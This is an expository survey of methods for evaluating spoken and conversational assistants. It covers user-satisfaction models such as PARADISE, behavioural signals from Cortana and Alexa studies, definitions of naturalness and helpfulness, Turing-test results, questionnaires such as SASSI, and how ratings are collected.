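In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan (1999) applied the method to real users of TOOT, a telephone system that looked up American train schedules on the web. Twenty AT&T summer employees, all new to spoken dialogue systems, did four tasks each, for a total of 80 conversations. One task was to find a train from Baltimore to Chicago at eight on a Saturday morning.

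After each call, participants reported the train they had found, which showed whether they had succeeded. They also answered eight questions, each scored from 1 to 5, including whether the system was easy to understand, whether it understood them, whether the pace was right and whether they would use it regularly. The sum, from 8 to 40, was their satisfaction. The best-fitting formula was

Satisfaction = 0.45 N(recognition) + 0.33 N(task success) − 0.14 N(elapsed time)

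where recognition is how accurately TOOT interpreted what the caller said. The formula explained 55% of the variance. A difference of one standard deviation in recognition counted about three times as much as the same difference in time, and Litman and Pan concluded that efficiency was less central than people in the field often assumed.

Recognition's weight in the formula comes partly from the design of the questionnaire. One of the eight questions asked whether the system had understood the caller, so recognition would predict part of the total even if callers cared about it no more than anything else. The 55% also describes how well the formula fits the 80 conversations used to produce it, and a formula usually fits those better than it fits new ones.

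The experiment also tested the effect of letting users change TOOT's dialogue strategy. Half the participants could say "change strategy" at any time to make TOOT ask more specific questions or confirm more of what it heard. They succeeded in 80% of their conversations, compared with 55% for the others, and their average satisfaction was 31.6, compared with 26.7. The benefit depended on TOOT's initial strategy. When TOOT began with open questions and no confirmation, the option to change strategy raised willingness to use it again from 1.7 to 3.8 out of 5. When TOOT began cautiously, the option made little difference (3.5 and 3.6), and recognition was slightly worse. Litman and Pan speculate that callers accepted the slightly worse recognition in return for a sense of control. Each of these groups had only five people, so the evidence is thin, but a sense of control could affect satisfaction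 without appearing in the formula.

### Other systems and other users

The formula for TOOT left 45% of the variance unexplained. Better measures might account for some of this, but no record of the conversation can account for all of it if users differ in taste. Ana and Ben, for example, got the same list of wallets but rated it 5 and 2. If their conversations were identical, any formula that uses only the conversation must predict the same rating for both. The best single prediction is 3.5, which is wrong by 1.5 for each of them. Collecting more conversations would improve the estimate of the average rating but wouldn't reduce this error. The TOOT figures don't show how much of the 45% comes from differences in taste.

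A larger follow-up by Walker and others in 2000 tested how well the weights carried over. According to Deriu and colleagues, it covered 544 conversations with TOOT and two other systems: ELVIS, which read out email, and ANNIE, which handled voice dialling and messages.

| Conversations used to fit the formula | Conversations used to test it | Variance explained in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of all three systems | The remaining 10% | 50% |
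| 90% of ELVIS | TOOT | 55% |
| 90% of ELVIS | ANNIE | 36% |
| Novices | Experienced ANNIE users | 4% |

The weights carried over from reading email to finding trains without much loss, but weights fitted on novices explained only 4% of the variation in experienced users' satisfaction. The change of system is probably not the main reason, since a formula fitted on ELVIS still explained 36% for ANNIE. Experienced users may care about different things. A novice may be delighted to be understood at all, while someone who calls every day minds the wait. It is also possible that the experienced users' conversations mostly went well and their ratings hardly varied, which would leave little to explain. The 4% result is consistent with either explanation.

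Walker and colleagues had warned against applying a formula to other systems or tasks without testing it, and the follow-up suggests the same caution for other users. PARADISE produces one set of weights for everyone in the sample. If Ana mainly minds failed tasks and Ben mainly minds repairs, the regression will produce weights somewhere in between, which may describe neither of them. Deriu and colleagues report that a 2008 study by Engelbrecht and others confirmed this limitation by testing the method's predictions for individual users.

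### Reading satisfaction from a user's actions

A company cannot calculate kappa for everyday conversations because it rarely knows the users' goals, but it can see how users react. If Ben gets the list of cheap wallets and immediately asks for wallets with free returns, his second request shows that the list did not meet his needs, even though nobody recorded his goal. Behaviour can therefore reveal something about an individual user that comparing responses with a fixed answer would miss.

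Jiang, Awadallah and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants*, tried to link measured performance to user satisfaction with Cortana, Microsoft's assistant for phones and computers. Sixty interns at an IT company each did four web searches, a two-minute chat, and five tasks that used the phone's functions or looked up everyday information, such as sending a text message or checking the weather, for a total of 600 sessions. The researchers described each task aloud, because many participants in a pilot study had simply read the written instructions to the phone. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were, how well Cortana had recognized their words and how well it had understood their intent.

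For the device tasks, Jiang and colleagues coded each step as one of a few actions. A user could give a command, say yes or no, answer a question, or select an option. Cortana could carry out an operation, ask for confirmation, ask a question, offer options, search the web, report an error, or do nothing. If a user asks Cortana to call James, says yes when asked to confirm the contact, and gets the call, the sequence is command, confirm, yes, execute. A program could assign the codes for users' actions almost as well as a person.

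They then estimated how likely each action was after the two before it, separately for satisfied and dissatisfied sessions. The probability of a whole session is the product of these estimates:

P(S | L) = Πᵢ P(aᵢ | aᵢ₋₂, aᵢ₋₁, L)

where S is the session, L is either "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", and aᵢ is the i-th action. In the simplest version, the program picks whichever label makes the session more probable.

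Cortana carried out the first command 3.84 times as often in satisfied sessions as in dissatisfied ones. If a session continued after Cortana had carried out an operation, the user was usually dissatisfied, presumably because they were correcting the result or trying again. Satisfied users averaged 1.68 requests per device task, compared with 4.12 for dissatisfied users.

With added signals such as request length and speech recognizer confidence, the program separated satisfied from dissatisfied sessions with 88.6% accuracy for device tasks, 82.2% for web search and 71.5% for chat. Jiang and colleagues suspect that open-ended tasks are harder because people judge them differently. For example, one user may want Cortana to be funny, while another wants it to talk like a real person. This would fit the idea that judgments of quality depend more on the user for chat than for phone calls. But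 the program also had less information about chat, because the action codes applied only to device tasks and there were just 60 chats to learn from. The three accuracies are also hard to compare because the researchers chose the cut-off between "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" separately for each kind of task.

Sorting sessions into two groups is also much easier than predicting the rating a user will give. Deriu and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Hara and others that used sequences of three actions to predict either a rating from 1 to 5 or a failed task. These predictions were right only 34.4% of the time, but the same kind of model could tell with 94.7% accuracy whether the task had succeeded.

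### Completion and effort

A study with a similar design asked what satisfaction with Cortana depended on. Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, asked sixty people to control a phone, search the web and carry out longer searches by conversation. After each task, participants reported whether they had completed it, how much effort it took and how satisfied they were. The correlations with satisfaction were:

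| | Controlling the phone | Web search | Search by conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Effort | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.80 |

Kiseleva and colleagues concluded that evaluators cannot infer satisfaction from task completion when people are looking for information. Someone may find the hotel they wanted and still be annoyed that it took eight attempts.

The figures probably exaggerate the contrast. Most participants completed their web searches, so completion varied too little to correlate strongly with satisfaction. In the 2015 study, Jiang and colleagues asked participants to rate their success rather than report whether they had completed the task, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with satisfaction in web search. Effort may also look more important than it is, because the same person rated effort and satisfaction one after the other. A participant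 in a bad mood could give poor marks for both.

In one of the longer, multi-part tasks, participants chose a holiday destination, checked the weather, found a hotel and asked for directions. They were happy with simple weather questions but less satisfied with these longer tasks, even though the individual answers were of comparable quality. Kiseleva and colleagues think this is because Cortana sometimes lost track of the conversation, so that a user who had already found a city and a hotel had to start again. Users lose much more work when this happens at the last step than at the first.

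They also concluded that averaging a user's ratings for the parts of a task does not give the user's rating for the whole. The overall rating had a correlation of 0.50 with the average, 0.69 with the lowest rating and 0.71 with the highest. These figures are hard to reconcile, because in a task with two parts the average is exactly halfway between the lowest and highest ratings, so its correlation cannot be lower than both of theirs. Tasks with three parts could lower it, but probably not to 0.50. The drop in satisfaction on longer tasks is better evidence that a whole task can go worse than its parts.

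### Clicks, repeated requests and touch

Search engines have long treated a click as a sign that the user found something useful, but this works badly for an assistant that shows or speaks the answer directly. In the web-search part of the same study, 576 of 607 queries ended without a click, although participants were satisfied with most of the tasks.

Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, looked for better signals of satisfaction in the searches users made by conversation. Users were satisfied with 64% of these, so a program that always guessed "satisfied" would be right 64% of the time. A program that used the number of queries and clicks was right 71% of the time, but it caught only 30% of the conversations that left users dissatisfied. Adding signals from voice and touch raised accuracy to 81%, and the program then caught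 73% of the unsatisfying conversations. Those are usually the ones developers need to find, because they show what to fix.

Most of the gain came from voice, although the paper emphasizes touch. When a speech recognizer mishears "WhatsApp" as "what's up", the written requests look different even though they sound alike. Comparing the sounds of successive requests helped the program detect when users repeated themselves, and this alone raised accuracy to 78.5%. Adding touch signals, such as swipes and the time an answer stayed on the screen, raised it only to 78.8%. Accuracy reached 81% when the program also treated Cortana's own answers separately from ordinary web results.

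That separation helped because the same behaviour can mean opposite things. Users who kept a large part of the response in view tended to be satisfied when Cortana answered directly (a correlation of 0.35) but dissatisfied when it sent them to ordinary web results (−0.35). Kiseleva and colleagues suggest that many of the users who didn't scroll through the web results had never meant to search the web, but ended up there because Cortana misheard them or lost track of the conversation.

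People might differ in the same way. One user might repeat a request three times before giving up, while another abandons the task after the first mistake. A program that counts repetitions would miss the second user's frustration. The Cortana studies don't show how common this is, because they report accuracy for all participants together. Most of their participants were students and interns in their twenties, so even the averages may not hold for older users or people who rarely use a phone.

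### Novice and experienced users of Alexa

In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019) of Amazon tried to address PARADISE's failure to carry over from novices to experienced users. They recruited five people with little experience of Alexa and five regular users. The ten participants pursued 40 goals, such as finding a film's cast and then playing its soundtrack, and rated each of their 1,042 conversations from 1 to 5.

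The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with users' ratings. The model separated satisfactory from unsatisfactory conversations with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for a version without estimates of each response's quality. Those estimates came from a second model trained on the scores of outside raters, who do not always agree with users. The average of these estimates over the conversation was the most useful predictor of a user's rating, followed by the speech recognizer's confidence.

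A correlation of 0.60 corresponds to 36% of the variance, but this is not comparable with the 55% for TOOT. Bodigutla and colleagues tested their model on conversations it had not seen, and they predicted a single rating rather than the sum of eight ratings, which tends to be steadier. The 79% is not comparable with the Cortana figures either, because Bodigutla and colleagues counted a rating of 3 as satisfactory, while the 2016 study of voice and touch counted it as dissatisfied.

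The study does not show whether the model works equally well for novices and experienced users. Bodigutla and colleagues trained it on both groups together and did not report separate results. They also split the conversations at random into training and test sets. With about a hundred conversations per person, the test set almost certainly included people whose other ratings were in the training data. They could have checked whether the problem with PARADISE remained by training the model on the five novices and testing it on the five regular users, though five people are too few to represent a group.

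Some evidence suggests that information about the user helps predict satisfaction. Deriu and colleagues report a 2015 study by Schmitt and Ultes in which people rated a bus-information system after every turn. Predictions based on the system's logs and the users' emotions had a correlation of 0.67 with these ratings. Adding facts about the user, such as age and gender, raised the correlation to 0.74. This might mean that different kinds of people judge the same events differently. In a small group, though, age and gender can be enough to identify a particular person, so the model may have learned which individuals rated harshly.

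### The user's words and voice

Language models make much of the earlier coding work unnecessary. Instead of defining a list of actions, an evaluator can give a language model the transcript and ask how satisfied the user probably was. The model can consider a complaint or a sarcastic "thanks" that an action code would miss. But when two users have the same conversation and like it to different degrees, the model has no basis for giving them different scores unless it also has information about each user.

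People can sound patient or annoyed while saying the same words, so a recording contains information that a transcript lacks. In *Beyond Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 49 people to talk to three voice assistants built on the same language model. One was warm, replied without added delay and had a clear voice. Another had a flat tone, a 4.5-second delay and background noise. The third was irritable and unhelpful, with a nine-second delay and a voice that kept breaking up. The researchers compared features of the users' speech, such as pitch, speed and pauses, with questionnaires the users filled in after each assistant.

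Several features were correlated with reported satisfaction, and a model trained on them distinguished good, neutral and bad experiences better than chance. Ma and colleagues see speech as a possible alternative to questionnaires, which interrupt the user and rely on memory. However, the three assistants were so different that almost anyone would prefer the warm one. A model could do well by detecting which assistant a person was talking to, for example because people speak differently after a nine-second silence. Distinguishing satisfied from dissatisfied users of the same assistant is harder.

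Voices also differ for reasons unrelated to satisfaction. Ma and colleagues note that accents, microphones and individual ways of speaking make it hard to apply a model to new people, and they recommend comparing each person's speech with how that person usually speaks. If Ana makes a request slowly, she might be repeating herself for an assistant that keeps mishearing her, or she might always talk slowly. The evaluator needs earlier recordings of her speech to tell which. A personal assistant that she uses every day could collect these, but a test with new participants has to record enough ordinary speech from each one first.

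## Defining naturalness and helpfulness before scoring them

If a user rates an assistant 2 out of 5 because it felt unnatural, the developer doesn't know what to change. The voice may have been flat, the wording may have been stiff, or the user may have had to phrase every request in a particular way. Before scoring naturalness, an evaluator has to choose one of these meanings, write a question about it, and decide who should answer, and helpfulness needs the same preparation.

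Researchers often score a quality without defining it. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people judged computer-generated text. The papers used more than 200 names for the qualities being judged, and more than half the time they gave no definition. Howcroft and colleagues compared the definitions and questions behind those names and reduced them to 71 distinct qualities. They found that papers sometimes used different names for the same quality or the same name for different ones. Two laboratories that report naturalness scores of 4.2 and 3.8 may therefore have measured different things.

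### Four meanings of "natural"

| Meaning | A question for the judge | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent language | Is the sentence grammatical and idiomatic? | "Your timer is set since ten minutes" |
| Human-like speech | Does this recording sound like a person? | A correct sentence in a monotone |
| Human-like conversation | Might a person have replied like this at this point? | Answering "I'm exhausted" with a definition of exhaustion |
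| Ease of use | Could you say what you wanted in your own words? | An assistant that accepts only fixed commands |

Each meaning requires different evidence. A judge can assess fluency from one written sentence and speech from a short recording, but needs the preceding turns to assess whether conversation is human-like. Only someone who has used the assistant can say whether it was easy to use. Fluency now rarely distinguishes assistants, because nearly all current language models write grammatical English.

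The meanings of "natural" can also conflict. In *Keep it Short*, Haas, Rietzler and colleagues (2022) mention interviews in which twenty voice interface designers described natural human speech as often indirect and inefficient. The designers wanted to leave those qualities out of a "natural" interface, so by "natural" they meant something closer to "easy" than to "human-like".

People asked to rate several qualities separately may still give scores that reflect one overall impression. Haas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kühne and others in which listeners compared a human voice with a synthetic one and with the voice of a humanoid robot. The human voice scored higher on naturalness and on eight other qualities, including intelligibility, trustworthiness and enthusiasm. It may have been better in all nine ways, but listeners who just liked it more could have given the same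 scores.

### How people describe a human-like assistant

Researchers can ask people to supply the words instead of imposing their own definition. *Mapping Perceptions of Humanness in Speech-Based Intelligent Personal Assistant Interaction* (Doyle, Edwards and colleagues, 2019) did this with 21 people from a European university. Each participant asked Alexa, Siri and a member of the research team the same nine questions. These included "How are you today?" and requests for the square root of a three-digit number and an opinion of a famous person.

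The participants then listed words for the similarities and differences between the three conversations, and gave each word an opposite that fitted their meaning. One person's opposite of "personal" might be "formal", and another's might be "fake". Finally, they marked where the human, Alexa and Siri fell on a line between each word and its opposite. This procedure, called the repertory grid technique, shows which distinctions a person makes without prompting.

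The participants produced 266 pairs, or about 13 each. The researchers sorted these into eight themes:

- what the partner knows
- interpersonal connection
- the content of its language
- its performance and capabilities
- how the conversation runs
- its identity and role
- its voice
- how people can behave towards it

Two researchers independently assigned the pairs to themes and agreed with a kappa of 0.76, so the themes were reasonably clear. The largest theme was knowledge, with 72 pairs, and 48 pairs concerned interpersonal connection. Participants saw the assistants as more formal, factual and impersonal, and less authentic, than the human.

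A single question about how human an assistant seemed would combine all eight themes into one score. An assistant with a perfect voice and no opinions could score the same as one with a flat voice and interesting opinions, even though they need different improvements.

Participants also disagreed about whether particular remarks sounded human. Alexa told one person that it liked Queen, which that person found "very human-like". Another heard Alexa make a reference to *The X-Files*, immediately pictured the Silicon Valley programmer who had written it, and thought Alexa was trying too hard. Counting personal remarks as signs of humanness would include both, even though the second made Alexa seem less human to the person who heard it.

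The participants were 23 years old on average, and most rarely or never used voice assistants. One participant gave talking about David Bowie for ten minutes as an example of something only the human could do, but today's language models can do it too. The proportions among the themes would probably change if someone repeated the study. Doyle and colleagues asked people how the human and the assistants differed, not how humanlike they want an assistant to be.

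### What people imagine a perfect assistant would say

In *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants*, Völkel, Buschek and colleagues (2021) asked 205 native speakers of British English, aged 18 to 80, to imagine living with a voice assistant that had no technical limitations. Participants read eight everyday situations and wrote both sides of the conversation they would like to have. In one situation, the user had an important meeting the next morning and tended to oversleep; in another, the user's friends had run out of funny stories. Participants could decide who spoke first and how much the assistant talked.

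Most participants wrote conversations that went beyond commands and confirmations. The assistants in these conversations were smart, offered things unprompted and knew about the user. But participants differed over the assistant's role, and over whether it should joke or express opinions. An evaluator could reasonably test every assistant for knowledge of the user, but rewarding jokes would penalize an assistant that suited many of these people.

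Völkel and colleagues measured five broad personality traits, including extraversion, and found some relationships with the conversations people wrote, but the correlations were low. They had planned the study to detect correlations of about 0.2, the size they expected from earlier work on personality and language. A correlation of 0.2 explains only 4% of the variance, so even a reliable link of that size would be little help in predicting from a personality questionnaire whether a particular person wants jokes.

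People may also react differently to an assistant they use for a year than to one they imagine. Someone who writes a witty assistant into a scene about a party may soon tire of the wit when it comes with their alarm every morning. The study shows that people's ideals differ, but it cannot show how much their reactions to a real assistant would differ.

### An assistant that doesn't use full sentences

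Haas and colleagues gave common requests to Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant, and nearly all the replies were full sentences that repeated part of the request. Siri, for example, answered a request for a timer with "Okay, your timer is set for X minutes". They wondered whether an assistant that didn't try to talk like a person would serve people better.

The researchers built an assistant that ran in a web browser and could answer in full sentences or in either of two shorter styles. In an online study, 72 people each made eight requests in each of the three styles. The requests covered the weather, the calendar, news, a general knowledge question, music, a timer, a reminder and home automation. For home automation, the assistant changed the background colour of the web page.

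Participants had no clear overall favourite among full sentences and the two short styles. Keyword replies were the most popular for five of the eight requests. Participants preferred full sentences for the news and, by a small margin, for setting a timer, and a very brief confirmation for the home automation command. Younger participants tended to like shorter replies. On average, participants found keyword replies about as useful and likeable as full sentences, but more efficient and sometimes easier to understand.

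These replies were less like human conversation but at least as easy to use, so the same assistants would rank differently under the two meanings of "natural". Judges told to reward human-like conversation would favour the full sentences, even for requests where users preferred keywords.

The study may underestimate the value of full sentences. Assistants repeat parts of a request partly so that the user can catch mistakes. If the assistant hears "fifteen minutes" as "fifty" and replies only "okay", the user won't find out until the food has burnt. A mistake over the colour of a web page is obvious and harmless, so a short confirmation is enough. Participants also used each style in one sitting, too briefly to learn how annoying longer replies become with repeated use.

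### Tests of human-likeness

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of human-likeness in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran this test with five-minute conversations. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. The expected figure would have been 50% if they couldn't tell the difference. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

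GPT-4.5 achieved this only with instructions to play a particular character, a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without the character, judges picked it as the human 36% of the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figure was 56% with the character and 38% without it. The instructions made the same underlying model better at imitating a stranger in a chat window, but gave it no new ability to book a flight or answer a medical question.

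A developer learns little from the percentage. If an assistant scores 40%, its answers may be too long, too polite or too well informed, and each problem would need a different change. Judges' reasons, which Jones and Bergen collected, can help, but the developer is then relying on what people say seemed unnatural rather than on the test score.

Some of the changes would also make the assistant worse. In an example from Turing's paper, the machine takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong, which helps it pass for a person. But someone who asks an assistant for a square root, as the participants in the 2019 study did, wants the right answer immediately, and giving it reveals that the assistant is a machine.

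A language model may not be a good substitute for a human judge. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (November 2026) describes a study in which people distinguished human-written texts from AI-generated ones more reliably than chatbots did. The seven models in the study included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are well behind current models, so the gap may have narrowed. Still, before using a model to score human-likeness, an evaluator should check its judgments against people's.

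### Whose aims define helpfulness

AI companies now publish descriptions of how their assistants should behave, and these include accounts of helpfulness. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to pay attention to several things about the people it works for:

- what they want from this exchange, read neither too literally nor too freely
- the deeper goal behind the request
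- unstated standards that the answer should meet
- their right to make their own decisions
- their wellbeing

Suppose Ben asks for wallets under £50. The relevant facts about Ben are that he wants a list, that his deeper goal is a present the recipient can return, and perhaps that he expects delivery before the birthday, though he hasn't said so.

OpenAI's Model Spec also refers to particular people. In the 2025 versions, the assistant should help users and developers achieve their goals, and follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, which includes considering the person's underlying intent and likely preferences. Both companies set limits, so an assistant may have to follow the rules of the business that deploys it or refuse something dangerous. Within those limits, both define a helpful answer by what this user is trying to do.

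A rater often knows much less about that. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it told its raters that a helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the user's task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reproduces the instructions, which also told raters to reward an answer to the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and to mark down long, rambling answers. This definition is close to the one in the Model Spec. But most raters were reading a stranger's request, so they had to guess the intention from the text. A rater who saw "wallets under £50" couldn't know about the birthday.

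In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had raters hold their own conversations with the model and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. Unlike OpenAI's raters, who had a shared definition but knew little about the user's aims, these raters knew what they had asked for and why. But Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant, so two raters could reward different things under the same name.

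An evaluator can get both by asking users to state their aims before the conversation and writing each one down as a separate criterion. An outsider can then check the links for the return policy and delivery date Ben wanted. However, Ben may not realize he has a standard until a reply fails to meet it. Wellbeing is even harder to assess, because Ben may be wrong about what is good for him.

### From a broad word to things a judge can observe

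Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, broke down an even broader idea, whether an assistant supports human flourishing. They turned concepts from experts and existing benchmarks into 809 measures. Each measure pairs a behaviour that a judge can look for in a conversation with a label that marks it as good or bad. A language model judged whether the behaviours occurred in simulated conversations.

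The researchers ran 48,540 conversations with ten models, six per measure for each model. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. Experts reviewed some of the language model's verdicts, and their majority view matched the model's in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667.

That level of agreement suggests that the judge could usually recognize the behaviours. Whether the behaviours deserve their labels is a separate question. Models did worst at supporting users' learning and skills, and a test might reasonably reward an assistant for explaining how to solve a problem instead of just solving it. A student might be grateful for the explanation, but someone with a meeting in five minutes needs the answer. Both could agree that the assistant explained the method and still disagree about whether it should have.

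Evaluators also have to choose how to combine the measures, because the transcripts don't determine this. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the ranking of the models changed with the weights given to the measures and with the age of the simulated user.

### Questionnaires

A questionnaire asks users about several aspects of a quality and combines their answers. A well-known one for voice systems is SASSI, the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces, which Hone and Graham published in 2000. Users say how far they agree with 34 statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements form six groups:

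| Scale | Number of statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the system's responses | 9 | The system is accurate |
| Likeability | 9 | The system is friendly |
| Cognitive demand | 5 | I felt confident using the system |
| Annoyance | 5 | The interaction with the system is repetitive |
| Habitability | 4 | I always knew what to say to the system |
| Speed | 2 | The interaction with the system is fast |

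Habitability is how well the user's own way of speaking fits what the system can handle, so it is close to naturalness in the sense of ease of use.

To score a scale, the evaluator reverses the answers to negative statements by subtracting them from 8, then averages all the answers. If Ana gives 6 to "The system is accurate" and 2 to "The system is unreliable", the second answer becomes 6, and her average is 6. Mixing positive and negative statements also helps catch people who agree with everything. Someone who answers 7 to both statements would average 4.

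Hone and Graham began with a longer list of statements and collected more than 200 completed questionnaires about eight systems. They then used factor analysis to group statements whose answers tended to rise and fall together, so the six scales reflect how people answered. One surprising grouping is the likeability scale, which combines statements about whether the system was useful and whether the user felt in control with statements about whether it was friendly and pleasant. SASSI therefore has no separate score for helpfulness, and the likeability score alone cannot show whether users found an assistant useful or just pleasant.

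The usual check on a scale's consistency is Cronbach's alpha. If the answers to k statements have similar variances and an average correlation of r with each other, then approximately

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

If statements have an average correlation of 0.5, nine of them give an alpha of 0.90 and two give 0.67. SASSI's alphas are similar, at about 0.9 for the nine-statement scales and about 0.7 for speed. More statements make a score steadier because random errors from wording and attention partly cancel out.

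A high alpha doesn't show that a scale is valid, meaning that it measures what its name suggests. Answers to nine statements about accuracy could correlate because they all reflect the user's mood. To check validity, an evaluator can compare scores on the accuracy scale with the number of words the system misheard. Accuracy scores should correlate with these errors, and more strongly than speed scores do. The evaluator can also check whether different groups understand the statements in the same way. For example, "I always knew what to say to the system" made sense when systems accepted a limited set of phrases. Users of current language models can say almost anything, so they might think the statement is about running out of things to say.

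### Asking the assistant about itself

An evaluator could also give a questionnaire to the assistant instead of its users. Models answer personality questionnaires consistently, but their answers are poor evidence of how they behave. This might have been partly because psychologists wrote the questionnaires for people, so Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, built one around things that language models do. It had 300 items, 60 of them based on scenarios. Contreras gave it to 25 models, and their answers still did not predict their behaviour.

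Serapio-García, who studies personality tests for chatbots, similarly warns in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable in a questionnaire and then behave aggressively in a real task.

Evaluators therefore do better to examine what the assistant writes. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) provides software that uses language models to label the personality traits in replies. The software can also show which traits people tend to favor when they choose between pairs of replies, so an evaluator can measure how strongly a reply shows a trait separately from whether people prefer it.

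### One personality score for everyone

In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced PersonalityBench, a benchmark that covers qualities such as naturalness and warmth and reports the same scores for all users. How much readers can conclude from such a score depends on who the judges are and what question they answer.

Artificial Analysis scores presentation in another benchmark, AA-Briefcase, by comparing models in pairs. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a judge compares two models' work on the same office task and either chooses the one with the more professional presentation or declares a tie. For each comparison, the company picks the judge at random from three language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It then converts the judgments into strength scores using a model related to Bradley–Terry that also accounts for the quality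 of the judge. PersonalityBench does not appear in that document's tables of evaluations, so its scores for naturalness and warmth may come from a different procedure.

Artificial Analysis uses three judge models to reduce the bias of a model towards work from its own family. This helps if each judge favours its own family, but it doesn't correct a bias that all three share. If all three rated responses with exclamation marks as warmer, the panel would reward exclamation marks as reliably as a single judge would. Only a comparison with judgments from different kinds of people could reveal a shared bias like this.

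A single score for warmth could still be useful if warmth is clearly defined and the judges have passed such a comparison. It could show that an update had made an assistant noticeably colder, or that one model ignores a user's bad news while another responds to it. People may well agree about differences that large. Used this way, the score describes the assistant, as sweetness describes a wine, and it can be the same for every user.

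Ranking assistants by warmth also requires assuming that more warmth is better. The people who imagined their perfect assistants disagreed about humour and opinions, and those who tried short replies did not agree on a style. If Ana likes a chatty assistant and Ben wants a two-word reply when he sets a timer, they can agree on which of two assistants is warmer, but Ben will choose the colder one. A benchmark that reports warmth separately can help him find it. If it reports only an overall personality score, he cannot tell whether a low-scoring assistant is pleasantly brief or rude.

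## Collecting ratings, and choosing who gives them

After writing a clear question, such as "How satisfied were you with this conversation?", an evaluator has to decide who will answer it. The user knows what they wanted and how the conversation felt, but may not bother to reply. An outside rater can be paid to read or listen to the conversation and answer the question, but has to guess how the user felt. The evaluator must also choose whether to ask during the conversation or afterwards, and whether to ask for one overall score or several.

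### When to ask, and how much to ask

A score for every turn shows where a conversation went wrong. However, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013) explain in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that people who phone an information service are unlikely to rate every turn. Most of them just want a quick answer, and pressing a button or saying a number after each reply would lengthen a call they may be paying for. Volunteers in a laboratory will do it, but they don't actually need the information they ask for, such as bus times.

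A single score at the end is easier to collect, but it may not reflect every turn equally. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, had 32 crowd workers rate 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. A successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall score more than earlier turns did. By contrast, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, best predicted users' overall satisfaction when they gave more weight to the early turns. People who want a film may forgive a slow start if they end up with a good suggestion, while people with a factual question may care most about the first answer.

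Asking for several scores often produces less detail than it seems to. The workers in Siro and colleagues' study also scored six aspects of each conversation, such as relevance and task completion, and together these explained 84% of the variance in their overall scores. But the same worker gave all the scores for a conversation, so they may partly reflect one overall impression, a halo effect. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found a strong halo effect when crowd workers rated 200 conversations from the same collection on 18 scales. Their ratings of satisfaction, trust, and willingness to use the system or buy what it recommended were almost interchangeable. Müller and colleagues recommend asking outside raters about only a few qualities.

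Humanness was distinct from the general impression, but raters agreed on it less than on any other scale. This may be because both speakers in these conversations were people, so they differed little in humanness.

### Ratings from users of an Alexa cooking assistant

*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) studied TWIZ-v2, an assistant that guided people through recipes and do-it-yourself projects. Anyone in the United States with an Alexa device could use it. Over 12 months the researchers collected 30,000 conversations, leaving out very short ones and those with many unrelated requests, such as for music. Users could rate each conversation from 1 to 5 at the end, and they rated about 5,000 of them.

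The average rating was 3.44, but the ratings clustered at 1 and 5. Ferreira and colleagues think people mostly left a rating after a very good or very bad experience. If so, the other 25,000 conversations were probably more ordinary, and the average may not represent them.

A cluster of top ratings can also hide real differences. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) reports that users gave a 5 to 44% of the conversations in an older collection of about 3,600 chatbot conversations. An expert who read 50 of these gave 27 of them a 4 or less. The paper also mentions studies at Amazon in which users gave several conversations the same score but had a clear order of preference among them.

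TWIZ users who started a task gave an average rating of 3.84, compared with 3.05 for those who didn't, and users who completed one gave 4.17. Annoyed users are also more likely to leave early, so these differences don't show that completing a task made users satisfied. Ferreira and colleagues compared the ratings with 39 features of the conversations, including the user's requests, wordiness and response times. How far the user got through the task had the highest correlation with the ratings, but at 0.26 it accounts for only about 7% of the variance. Behaviour had predicted satisfaction much better in the Cortana studies, but those researchers assigned the tasks, collected a rating for each one, and combined many signals.

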